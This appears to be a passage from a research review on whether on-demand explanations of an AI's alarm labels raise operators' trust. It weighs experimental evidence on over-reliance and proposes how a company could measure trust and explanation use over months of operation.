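In the second experiment, students worked through 50 missions under each condition and rated their trust after each block. They trusted the Recommender more when they could ask for detail than when they had only low transparency (*d* = 0.24, p = 0.03). Trust was also higher with fixed high transparency, which showed the detail automatically, than with low transparency (*d* = 0.21, p = 0.051). Only the first difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the two effects are practically the same size, and a direct comparison between optional and automatic detail found no significant difference.

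The evidence for the 0.24 is also weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.45, and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.09. The company also can't compare this figure with the 0.15 in its own example. Each student worked under every condition, so *d* here is the average change in trust divided by how much that change varied across students, rather than by how much people differ in trust.

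The first experiment found no difference in trust, but it made a different comparison from the second. In one block, missions with low and high transparency alternated at random, and students rated their trust once for the whole block. They saw high transparency on half of those missions, and on 39% of missions in the block where they could choose. Because the amounts of detail were so similar, the similar trust ratings are unsurprising and don't contradict the second experiment.

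The comparison between adaptable and fixed low transparency is the closest in these experiments to the company's availability effect. Students had the Recommender's advice in both conditions, and the adaptable condition only let them choose to see more information about it. They did so on fewer than half the missions. If trust rose in proportion to the amount of detail students saw, the option should have had about 43% of the effect of automatic detail, or 0.09. The observed effect of 0.24 may be higher because students looked at the detail when it mattered most, or because knowing that they could look reassured them. The difference may also be due to chance, since 0.09 is well inside the confidence interval.

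The students' decisions improved less than their trust might suggest. In the first experiment, they followed right advice 88% of the time with low transparency, 91% when they could choose and 92% with high transparency. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. They also agreed more readily, with response bias (c) moving from −0.30 with low transparency to −0.42 when they could choose and −0.48 with high transparency. In the second experiment, students again followed right advice more often when they could ask for detail, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. The difference in bias was borderline significant (p = 0.050).

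Tatasciore and colleagues could not tell whether asking for detail helped students make better decisions, because the students asked for it on harder missions. The self-selection problem therefore also affects comparisons between missions.

### The need for practice

High transparency seems to help only after people have learned to interpret it. In the first block of the second experiment, the conditions did not differ in how often students followed correct advice, how well they told correct advice from incorrect, or how fast they decided. By the third block, students with fixed high transparency did better than those with fixed low transparency on all three measures, by about 0.6 standard deviations. These comparisons are between separate groups of about 30 students each, so the effect sizes are rough.

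Students who had the choice in the third block had already completed a full block with high transparency, but they still did no better than students with fixed low transparency. Lack of practice alone therefore doesn't explain why the choice didn't improve decisions. The company's protocol allows ten practice alarms before the main test, and operators may need far more before the explanations affect how well they judge labels.

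Because the benefit of high transparency was less clear than in their earlier work, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their own experiments on the vehicle task, each comparing fixed high with fixed low transparency. On average, high transparency led people to follow more correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the aid more. Sensitivity also rose, but only because people accepted more correct advice. They did not reject more wrong advice, and their bias towards agreeing increased.

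The pooled result is better evidence that detailed explanations can raise stated trust than either new experiment is. But it comes from one research group using one kind of task, and all the explanations were given automatically, so it can't show what happens when people have to ask for them.

### Hiding the advice along with the explanation

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues had people click a button to see the AI's advice as well as its explanation. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to choose, from lists of about ten, the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the photographs. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity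 in flavour. When the AI was wrong, its list left out the main source of carbohydrates, so a careful reader could have noticed the mistake.

Three designs were meant to make people think before they accepted the advice. One hid both the suggestion and the explanation until people clicked "See AI's suggestion". The second made them wait 30 seconds, and the third made them answer alone first. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was uncertain. Another condition had no AI. Each participant worked with two designs chosen at random.

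The main results compare the three designs that slowed people down, taken together, with the two simpler ones. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 48% of the time with the slower designs and 64% with the simpler ones. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the slower designs and 8% with the simpler ones. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same photographs, so when the AI was wrong, even people using the slower designs did worse than people with no AI. For the complete decision about which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, over-reliance was 26% with the slower designs and 30% with the simpler ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

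Participants rated their trust on a single statement about the AI's suggestions. Trust averaged 3.72 out of 5 with the slower designs and 3.91 with the simpler ones, not a significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Among those who scored high, trust was 3.56 with the slower designs and 3.89 with the simpler ones, a significant difference. Among those who scored low, it was 3.93 with both.

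Over-reliance also differed between these groups. With the simpler designs, people with a high need for cognition followed wrong suggestions 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with a low one. This doesn't show that they were more gullible, because the measure counts only wrong answers that match the AI's, and people with a low need for cognition more often picked some other wrong ingredient (38% of the time against 16%). This can't happen in the control room, where an operator who rejects a wrong label has made the right decision.

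Buçinca and colleagues give no separate results for the button and don't report how often people clicked it. They found no significant differences among the three slower designs, but they had little chance of finding any. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design, and the study recorded 663 decisions on wrong suggestions, or about 130 for each of the five designs. With so few, chance alone could produce a difference of 12 percentage points between two designs. The button may therefore have worked noticeably better or worse than the 30-second wait.

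The missing click rate matters even more, because people can't follow advice they haven't seen. Suppose people with the button skip the suggestion on a quarter of the photographs and never make the AI's mistake on their own. Suppose also that on the other photographs they follow wrong suggestions 64% of the time, the same rate as with a simpler design. Their over-reliance rate would be 0.75 × 64%, or 48%, which is 16 points lower even though nobody had read an explanation more carefully.

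The experiment is good evidence that people are less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they have to ask, wait or answer first. It doesn't show what happens when the AI's label is always visible and people have to click a button to see only the explanation.

### Different explanations behind the same button

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, varied the kind of explanation people could request during a task that used data about job applicants. One kind explained the individual prediction, and another gave statistics about the AI's training data. A third explained both the prediction and the model as a whole, and a hybrid combined statistics about the data with explanations of the model. In the control room, an explanation of the prediction might read "vibration counted most towards this label", and a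 statistic might read "of 300 similar alarms on record, 240 were real faults".

The four kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy or over-reliance. Because all participants had to ask to see an explanation, the experiment tests whether the content of an on-demand explanation matters, but not whether having one is better than having none. If participants seldom asked, the lack of a significant difference may also be due more to how rarely they saw the explanations than to the content.

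People who asked for assistance were less confident than people who didn't. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may undermine people's confidence in themselves. It seems at least as likely that people asked because they were already unsure. Another of their results fits this second explanation better: people who scored high on a questionnaire about curiosity and exploration asked less often and were more confident. If curiosity were the main reason for asking, they should have asked more. The company could find out whether low confidence comes before asking by recording operators' confidence before the button becomes active.

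### Asking questions in a conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people would use explanations better if they could get them from a chat assistant. The experiment had 306 participants in five groups of about 61. Each person judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, which was right for seven of the ten.

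One group saw the recommendation without any explanation. The other four could explore the same five kinds of explanation:

- the features that counted most for this applicant
- the general effect of a single feature, such as income
- the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation
- the recommendation for an altered version of the application
- the sequence of steps that led to the recommendation

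One group viewed the explanations on a dashboard with a tab for each. Two groups used an assistant that offered a menu of questions, and for one of these groups the assistant also commented on the features that the person had called important. The last group could type any question to an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

He and colleagues measured trust with three sets of questions. People with the dashboard or a menu-based assistant found the AI more understandable and predictable than the group without explanations did. The groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they thought the AI was or in their answers to the questions about trust itself. The abstract says that the conversational assistant led to higher trust than the dashboard, but the difference was not significant.

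The effect on decisions was much larger. He and colleagues report how often people agreed with the AI and how often they were right, and these two figures are enough to calculate reliance on right and wrong recommendations. For example, people without explanations agreed with 7.4 of the ten recommendations on average and made 6.2 correct decisions. This is possible only if they followed 5.3 of the seven right recommendations and 2.1 of the three wrong ones. The same calculation for all five groups gives these approximate rates:

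| Group | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Menu-based assistant | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Menu-based assistant with comments | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 87% | 93% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to follow the AI, and the increase was at least as large for wrong recommendations as for right ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 70% that people would have reached by accepting every recommendation. When people's first answer was right and the AI then gave wrong advice, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time. Those with the dashboard or a menu-based assistant kept theirs 23% to 29% of the time, and those with the GPT-4 assistant did so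 11% of the time.

People who used the GPT-4 assistant were also the worst at naming the features that had influenced the AI. Gaole He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent conversation makes people feel they understand a system better than they do. Some people also asked the assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If they treated its reply as a second opinion, that opinion may have persuaded them, rather than any explanation.

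The GPT-4 result warrants some caution because He and colleagues added this group in a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have prevented. The average time people spent also ranged from 22 minutes without explanations to 62 minutes with the GPT-4 assistant. The team excluded 107 of the 352 people recruited for the four original groups because they failed attention checks or left data incomplete. If more of the careless or impatient people dropped out of the longer conversations, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable.

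People using the assistants also had to open at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation before they could move on. They could choose which explanations to see, but they couldn't skip them all, as they could with a "Why?" button. The comparison with the group without explanations therefore measures the effect when nearly everyone looks at explanations. The effect of an optional button would probably be smaller.

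### Why the results differ

The table shows what people could choose in each experiment and what the researchers compared it with. Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment has two rows because it contains two useful comparisons.

| Experiment | What people could choose | Compared with | Stated trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vered and colleagues | Which information to see, and when | Explanations in a fixed order | Higher | Faster, about as accurate |
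| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | Low or high detail, before seeing the advice | A mixture of low and high detail | No significant difference | More right advice followed than with low detail alone |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | More detail at any time | Low detail | Slightly higher | More right advice followed, no more wrong advice rejected |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | More detail at any time | High detail on every mission | No significant difference | No significant difference |
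| Buçinca and colleagues | Whether to see the advice and explanation (pooled with two other designs) | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Slightly lower, not significant | Fewer wrong ingredients accepted |
| Cau and Spano | Whether to get assistance | Other kinds of on-demand explanation | Not a main outcome | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | Which explanations to see | Advice alone | Higher only for understandability | More right and more wrong advice followed |

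Trust was higher with on-demand explanations when the alternative was tedious, as in Vered and colleagues' fixed sequence, or gave people less information, as with low transparency. It was no higher when the alternative gave the same information without a request. So there is little sign that asking for an explanation raises trust by itself. People may instead respond to how much they can find out and how easily. That interpretation rests on only two comparisons with automatic explanations, and Buçinca and colleagues' result doesn't isolate the effect of the request button.

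Differences in when people saw the AI's advice can explain most of the disagreement about over-reliance. Over-reliance fell only in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, where the slower designs kept people from seeing the AI's suggestion straight away. In the other experiments that compared more explanation with less, people accepted wrong advice about as often or more often. The control room's labels appear with the alarms, so the company has no reason to expect a "Why?" button to produce the drop from 64% to 48%.

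He and colleagues found much larger changes in reliance among loan participants than Tatasciore and colleagues found among students, and several differences between the studies could have contributed. The loan participants had to open explanations, whereas the students could ignore them. The students also got feedback after every mission, which left less for an explanation to change. They had little room to follow correct advice more often, since they already followed 88% of it with low transparency in the first experiment, compared with 76% among loan participants without explanations.

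Request rates are harder to compare. People asked for information on 68% of trials in Vered and colleagues' simulation but on about 41% of missions across Tatasciore and colleagues' two experiments. The students in those experiments already had some information about the Recommender's priorities, which may have been enough for them on easy missions. Tatasciore and colleagues expect people to ask more often when an aid is less reliable, but they could not test this because they kept the Recommender's accuracy at 80% throughout.

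They also point out that experts might use the choice differently from students, who were still improving when the experiment ended. Their second experiment has the three conditions the company needs: little explanation, explanation on request and explanation every time. The company could repeat it with trained operators, assigning a separate group to each condition.

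## When stated trust and appropriate reliance come apart

The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study trusted the Recommender slightly more when they could ask for detail, but they were no more likely to reject its wrong advice. The questionnaire alone would have made the display look like a success, so evaluators have to interpret trust scores alongside a measure of how well people judged the advice.

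### Four possible results

With sensitivity (d′) as that measure, the company's experiment can have four results:

| Stated trust | Sensitivity | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | The explanations help operators judge labels, and operators think better of the AI. Install the button if operators also reject more wrong labels. |
| Rose | Did not rise | Operators think better of the AI but judge its labels no better. This is no reason to install the button for oversight. |
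| Did not rise | Rose | The explanations work. Install the button, and watch whether operators keep using it. |
| Did not rise | Did not rise | Check the log before blaming the explanations, because operators may not have opened them. |

Sensitivity could quite plausibly rise without trust, and a company that relies on questionnaires would then miss the benefit. Buçinca and colleagues found in their meal experiment that people coped best with the AI's mistakes when they used the designs they trusted and liked least. They worry that people would avoid such designs in practice, so the company should keep checking the log after it installs the button.

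To conclude that d′ "did not rise", the company needs data that rule out a worthwhile increase. Suppose it decides in advance that an increase of 0.2 would justify the button. In its experiment, d′ falls by about 0.05, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.15 after allowing for repeated decisions by the same operators. The true change then lies between about −0.20 and 0.10, so the company can rule out an increase of 0.2.

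### Why the control room should not install the button for oversight

With the button, average trust rose by 0.12 points and agreement rose from 70% to 84%, but sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.63. The increase in trust could be due to chance. If other plants repeated the experiment with 800 operators in each group and got the same averages, the confidence interval for the increase would run from 0.04 to 0.20, and the company could truthfully say that offering explanations increased trust.

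That would still not justify using the explanations for oversight. The company employs operators to catch the AI's mistakes, and the button reduces the number they catch from ten in 20 to six, while they feel better about the AI.

The rise in total correct decisions from 70 to 76 doesn't show that people review better, because accepting every label would bring the total to 80.

### How closely stated trust follows behaviour

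In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office, and analysed the answers of 298. Each person saw data on 15 students and judged whether each would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Some people saw the advice immediately, and others saw it after giving their own answer. About half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. Everyone then answered a version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire without its items on understandability and personal attachment.

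Trust scores correlated at only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in agreement. Among people who answered alone first, trust also correlated at 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer.

The short test may explain part of this weakness. Even if everyone had been equally inclined to accept the advice, chance over 15 decisions would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points, so there may have been little lasting difference between people for trust to predict. A longer test could show a closer link between trust and agreement.

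Better evidence that trust and reliance are distinct comes from factors that affected one but not the other. People who thought they knew enough about university studies reported more trust but did not rely on the AI more. Having people answer alone first increased over-reliance but had no overall effect on trust.

Explanations had no significant overall effect on trust or over-reliance in this experiment, but their effect on trust depended on the workflow. Among people who answered on their own before seeing the advice, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among people who saw the advice immediately, it averaged 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Control-room operators see the label as soon as the alarm goes off, so an experiment in which people answer first could show a rise in trust that wouldn't occur in the control room.

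The correlation of 0.25 also suggests that trust explains little of the button's effect on agreement. Even if the correlation arose entirely because trust increases agreement, a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in trust would increase agreement by only about half a percentage point (0.15 × 0.25 × 12.5), but agreement rose by 14 points. Most of that increase probably has another cause, such as a plausible reason appearing on the screen just as the operator decides.

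The link was stronger in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). A language model judged eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, and got four right. For each claim, people chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research. Two of the three groups saw written explanations, and everyone could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. People with higher trust scores used the verdict more often (r = 0.425) and were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the documents (r = −0.29).

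The questionnaire may account for some of the difference from Spillner and colleagues' result. Sun, who worked on the fact-checking experiment, calls the experiment's trust score "subjective reliance" in a later thesis. Four of the ten items are about whether people would depend on the system or act on its information. Answers to those items very likely predict reliance better than opinions about competence do.

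The 0.425 correlation is also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Within each of the three groups, the reported correlation between trust and using the verdict is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar average trust and used the verdict about equally often, so combining them could not produce a clearly positive correlation. The signs of the group correlations were most likely reversed, because participants' comments fit a positive link. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." But even with positive signs, no group's correlation reaches 0.425, so the true correlation may be smaller.

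Neither experiment reports separate correlations for right and wrong advice, so neither shows whether people who trust an AI follow it when they should. Buçinca and colleagues did separate the two. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its choice of ingredient to remove when that choice was wrong, but not when it was right. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, trust did not correlate significantly with following either right or wrong suggestions. The trust question asked specifically about the AI's suggestions for replacements, so a link would be most likely to appear there. One significant result out of four is weak evidence that trust leads mainly to over-reliance.

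Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, used a stricter test of behaviour, which was whether people would hand a decision to the AI without seeing its answer. The 360 participants first practised classifying five mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with a chart showing how much each feature counted towards the AI's prediction. They then saw 20 more mushrooms without the charts, and could classify each one themselves or delegate it to the AI. A right answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in another.

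Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions to the AI. Nearly nine in ten had little or no knowledge of mushrooms, and they got 44.8% wrong when they decided for themselves. The AI got about 20% of the delegated mushrooms wrong. At those error rates, a participant facing the higher penalty would lose about 3 points per decision by deciding alone and gain about 7 by delegating. Despite delegating so little, most participants said after the test that they tended to trust the AI. How often they had delegated explained only about 1% of the variation in that rating.

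The researchers conclude that people do not always act on the trust they report. The weak link between delegation and later trust is more convincing evidence for this than the low rate of delegation, which doesn't prove it alone because nobody can say how many decisions a person with "a tendency to trust" should hand over. Every participant practised with explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations contributed to the gap between reported trust and behaviour.

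### Why trust can rise without better judgement

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that an AI is competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The researchers tampered with the AI's input data so that its answers were wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

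People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. The belief about responsibility suggests a separate danger in the control room, because an operator who sees the label as the AI's decision has less reason to check it.

Matschak and colleagues randomised only the explanations, which had little measurable effect on trust or mistakes. Having explanations correlated at 0.10 with trust and at 0.11 with switches to wrong answers, and both figures could easily be due to chance. Explanations did make the AI seem more transparent, but their estimated standardised effect on wrong switches through transparency and then trust was only 0.04 (0.192 × 0.796 × 0.265). The links from transparency to trust and from trust to wrong switches compare people with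 different opinions of the AI, and a generally favourable impression could have raised their ratings of both transparency and trust.

The study also does not establish that trust encourages only bad changes of mind. Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, trust correlated at 0.26 with switches to wrong answers and at 0.17 with switches to right ones. A sample of 200 people is too small to distinguish these two correlations.

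Persuasive wording could increase reliance without changing people's opinion of the AI. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could mislead by quoting evidence selectively, but they did not vary how persuasive their explanations were. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* provides more direct evidence, reporting increased reliance on wrong predictions. In the fact-checking experiment, people used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without explanations and 32% or 39% of the time with them, depending on the type of explanation. These differences were not significant. The explanations quoted documents that people could open with one click, which may have made misleading passages easier to spot.

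An explanation can also make people feel that they no longer need to check the evidence. This mechanism has the best support, because Warren and colleagues assigned the explanations at random. Without explanations, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for at least one document. They did not make significantly more mistakes, perhaps because the explanations pointed them to the passages that mattered.

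Sun adds that people used the AI's verdict on 50% of claims when they said they had relied on the evidence, and on 64% when they had not. They may have consulted the evidence on claims they already doubted, so this doesn't prove that reading it made them more sceptical. In the control room, the company could log how often operators open the camera view or the sensor history. If operators with the button open these less often and catch fewer mistakes, the explanations are probably replacing checks that the company needs.

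### Is more trust a proper goal?

Some researchers think raising trust is worthwhile when people reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients from descriptions. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering alone and then again after seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

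Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. Across the experiments, trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with switching to the AI's answer. These correlations are not comparable with Spillner and colleagues' 0.25, because Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged all decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the differences between individuals.

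They then compared three arrangements: no explanations, an explanation every time, and an explanation only when the person's last trust rating was 4 or lower. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, which supported the AI's answer. When trust was low, the selective explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. The sum of under-reliance and over-reliance also fell, so people were not just agreeing with the AI more often. Explaining every answer helped less and made the doctors less accurate. When trust was above 8, arguments against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%.

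Some of the benefit may have come from waiting, because people who saw a supporting explanation could not give their final answer for 15 seconds. The researchers did not test the same pause without an explanation at moments of low trust, but they found that a ten-second pause reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust. The comparisons at low trust are also not fully random, because earlier explanations could affect who later reported low trust. With only 20 or 30 people per group, a few persistently distrustful participants could strongly influence the results.

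The system would be hard to use unchanged in a control room because it needs a trust rating after every decision. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from people's behaviour, and none reliably detected when it was low or high. A "Why?" button may partly replace the ratings if operators press it when they distrust a label. But operators who trust the AI too much are unlikely to press it, so they would miss the arguments against the label, which could help them most.

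Other researchers reject higher trust as a goal. Spillner and colleagues argue that designers should calibrate trust, not maximise it. Matschak and colleagues want explanations to support calibrated reliance, not just make a system seem transparent. On the strictest version of this view, explanations succeed only if they help operators tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, because a company that only wants more agreement can tell its operators to agree.

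Signal detection theory gives a way to compare the two positions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule of overriding a label only at odds of more than four to one makes the best response bias, in the standard model,

c = −ln(4) / d′.

For operators with a d′ of 0.67, the best c is about −2.1. They would accept 99% of right labels and 96% of wrong ones. If better explanations raised d′ to 2, the best c would be −0.7, and operators would accept 95% of right labels and only 38% of wrong ones. For every 100 alarms, the results would be:

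| | Right decisions | AI mistakes caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Current operators without the button | 70 | 10 |
| Current operators with the button | 76 | 6 |
| d′ of 0.67 with the best response bias | 80 | 1 |
| d′ of 2 with the best response bias | 89 | 12 |

If operators were more willing to agree with the AI, they could therefore make ten more correct decisions, which is a gain if only accuracy matters. But they would almost never override the AI, and they would do no better than the AI alone. To improve on the AI by a useful margin, they have to get better at telling its right labels from its wrong ones.

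Whether operators should trust the AI more depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best c is zero. By that standard, operators without the button already agree too readily, so encouraging them to trust the AI more would do harm.

Two-thirds of the labels that operators now reject are right, so accepting more of them at random would help only if a wrong acceptance is less than twice as bad as a wrong rejection. That may be true of a pump where the worst outcome is a wasted inspection, but not of a gas detector where a wrong "false alarm" label could hide a leak. More trust is a reasonable goal for the pump if the company doesn't depend on the operator to catch the AI's mistakes. For the gas detector, where the operator is the safeguard, the company should judge explanations by how many mistakes they help her catch.

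When operators reject too much good advice, the company should raise their trust with accurate information. Srinivasan and Thomason displayed "AI is thinking…" for ten seconds when trust was low, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. This did not noticeably reduce under-reliance. A record of how often the AI has been right on each type of alarm would be more honest, and would give operators a reason to trust it more on pump alarms without also trusting it more on gas alarms.

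## Measuring trust and explanation use in daily operation

The simulator shows how operators respond to the "Why?" button over a session or two, but the company will use the button for years. In that time, operators may get better at judging explanations, stop opening them, or start accepting labels out of habit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions, and only 51 of them dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

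### Switching the button on team by team

In a staggered introduction, teams get the button at different times, in random order, and the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. If every team got the button on the same day, the company could compare only before and after, and could mistake the effect of a quiet season or a batch of new sensors for an effect of the button. Everyone on a team should get the button at the same time because colleagues discuss the AI. Wang and Baiocchi likewise suggest randomising by group or site when people influence one another.

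They also recommend including some people who never get the assistance and some who get it and then lose it. Suppose the 400 operators work in 20 teams of 20, and a lottery assigns four teams to each row of the table below. Nobody has the button in the first two months, a baseline period that shows how the teams already differ. The last column gives invented results for the final two months.

| Teams | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | AI mistakes caught, months 7–8 |
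|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start | Off | On | On | On | 42% |
| Middle start | Off | Off | On | On | 37% |
| Late start | Off | Off | Off | On | 30% |
| Never | Off | Off | Off | Off | 50% |
| Withdrawn | Off | On | On | Off | 52% |

From the final column, the company can calculate the four effects that Wang and Baiocchi define:

- The immediate effect compares late starters with teams that never had the button: 30 − 50 = −20 points.
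- The habituation effect compares early starters with late starters: 42 − 30 = +12 points.
- The global effect compares early starters with teams that never had the button: 42 − 50 = −8 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares teams that lost the button with teams that never had it: 52 − 50 = +2 points.

In this example, the button at first does as much harm as it did in the simulator, but operators then recover more than half of the loss as they learn which explanations to doubt. A short experiment would have shown only the initial −20. For this pattern, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before live use, or an interface that is easier to learn. Strictly, the immediate effect is the effect at first use, so a two-month average already includes some habituation.

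Randomising explanations alarm by alarm would be simpler, but operators would then form only part of the habit. Suppose seeing every explanation eventually makes operators 20 percentage points more likely to agree with any label. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, seeing half of them raises agreement by only 10 points. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy (0.8 − 0.2), so the experiment would understate the gain in accuracy by six points.

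The staggered schedule removes this bias but gives noisier estimates. In the paper's simulations, it had the smaller overall error only with more than about 175 participants when the habit was this strong, and only with more than about 833 when the habit was half as strong. Those figures assume that each person has a separate schedule. Twenty teams provide less information than 400 individuals, so the company is unlikely to detect small effects.

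### Surveys and logs over several months

Operators won't fill in a full trust questionnaire every week. The company could ask one question at the end of a shift every fortnight, and use the full questionnaire after the baseline and after each two-month period.

Missing answers can make trust appear to change. Suppose 12 operators in a team rate their trust at 3.8 and the other eight rate it at 3.0, for an average of 3.48. If four of the eight stop answering, the average rises to 3.60 although nobody has changed their mind. That rise of 0.12 is as large as the button's effect in the simulator.

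Surveys and ratings in real workplaces can miss many users' opinions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI tool that warns clinicians of possible errors at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Every clinician with the tool who answered the final survey said that it improved their care, but only 63% answered. Optional ratings are even rarer. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of AI-written reports.

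Request logs have no such gaps, but the company has to read them over months. Operators may press a new button out of curiosity and then lose interest, so the company should plot request rates by weeks since each team got the button. Use can also grow. An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports its use in 16 clinics over three months. In July 2024, clinicians used it in 29% to 54% of consultations, depending on the clinic. By September, seven clinics exceeded 60%, so a company that stopped counting after four weeks would have underestimated demand.

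The analysis should follow the same people over time, because those who dislike a system tend to drop out of its logs. Haddad and colleagues did this with researchers who used two AI literature tools between February and August 2025, and found that users looked more closely at the cited evidence as they gained experience. These users had chosen the tools and wanted sources, so operators may not develop the same habit.

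A falling request rate may also mean that operators have found a better explanation elsewhere on the screen. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers of a clinical AI system expected to need standard explanation methods such as LIME, but the clinicians didn't ask for detailed explanations. They judged the AI by a graph of its predictions, one for every five seconds. A count of button presses would not have included their use of this graph.

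### When nobody knows the right answer

Engineers know the cause of every alarm in the simulator, but at the plant they mostly investigate alarms that operators treat as real. What the company learns about the AI's mistakes therefore depends on the operator decisions it wants to evaluate.

Suppose the AI wrongly labels 40 real faults as false alarms, and operators accept 24 of those labels, so the over-reliance rate is 60%. They reject the other 16 and send engineers, who find the faults. Nobody inspects the 24, but six are discovered when equipment fails. The records now contain 22 known wrong labels, six of which operators accepted, so over-reliance appears to be 27%.

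Wrong "real fault" labels distort the records in the opposite direction. If operators accept 24 of 40 such labels, engineers visit and find nothing wrong, which reveals all 24 mistakes. Nobody learns that operators were right to dismiss the other 16, so over-reliance appears to be 100% when it is again 60%.

Engineers can correct this by inspecting a random sample of the alarms that nobody would otherwise check. If they promptly inspect a quarter of these alarms, they should find about six of the 24 missed faults and four of the 16 correct dismissals. Counting each of these cases four times brings both rates back to about 60%.

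Delays in discovering faults cause a similar problem. If hidden faults take up to 90 days to surface, operators will seem to have missed fewer faults last month than six months ago. The company should wait 90 days before scoring each month's alarms.

### Expert review of a random sample

Experts can review past cases where inspection is impractical. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, before Penda's managers and coaches began promoting the tool, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and could have been due to chance.

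These ratings are an imperfect measure of the quality of care. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also worked from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyse it.

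Reviewers' mistakes matter most when the AI is seldom wrong. Suppose it mislabels 20 of 1,000 alarms and operators accept 14 of those labels, an over-reliance rate of 70%. Suppose reviewers also mistake 5% of the 980 correct labels for errors, which adds 49 labels to the error count. If operators accept 87.5% of correct labels, the measured over-reliance rate rises to 82%. At least two experts should therefore check each apparent error without seeing the AI's label or the operator's decision.

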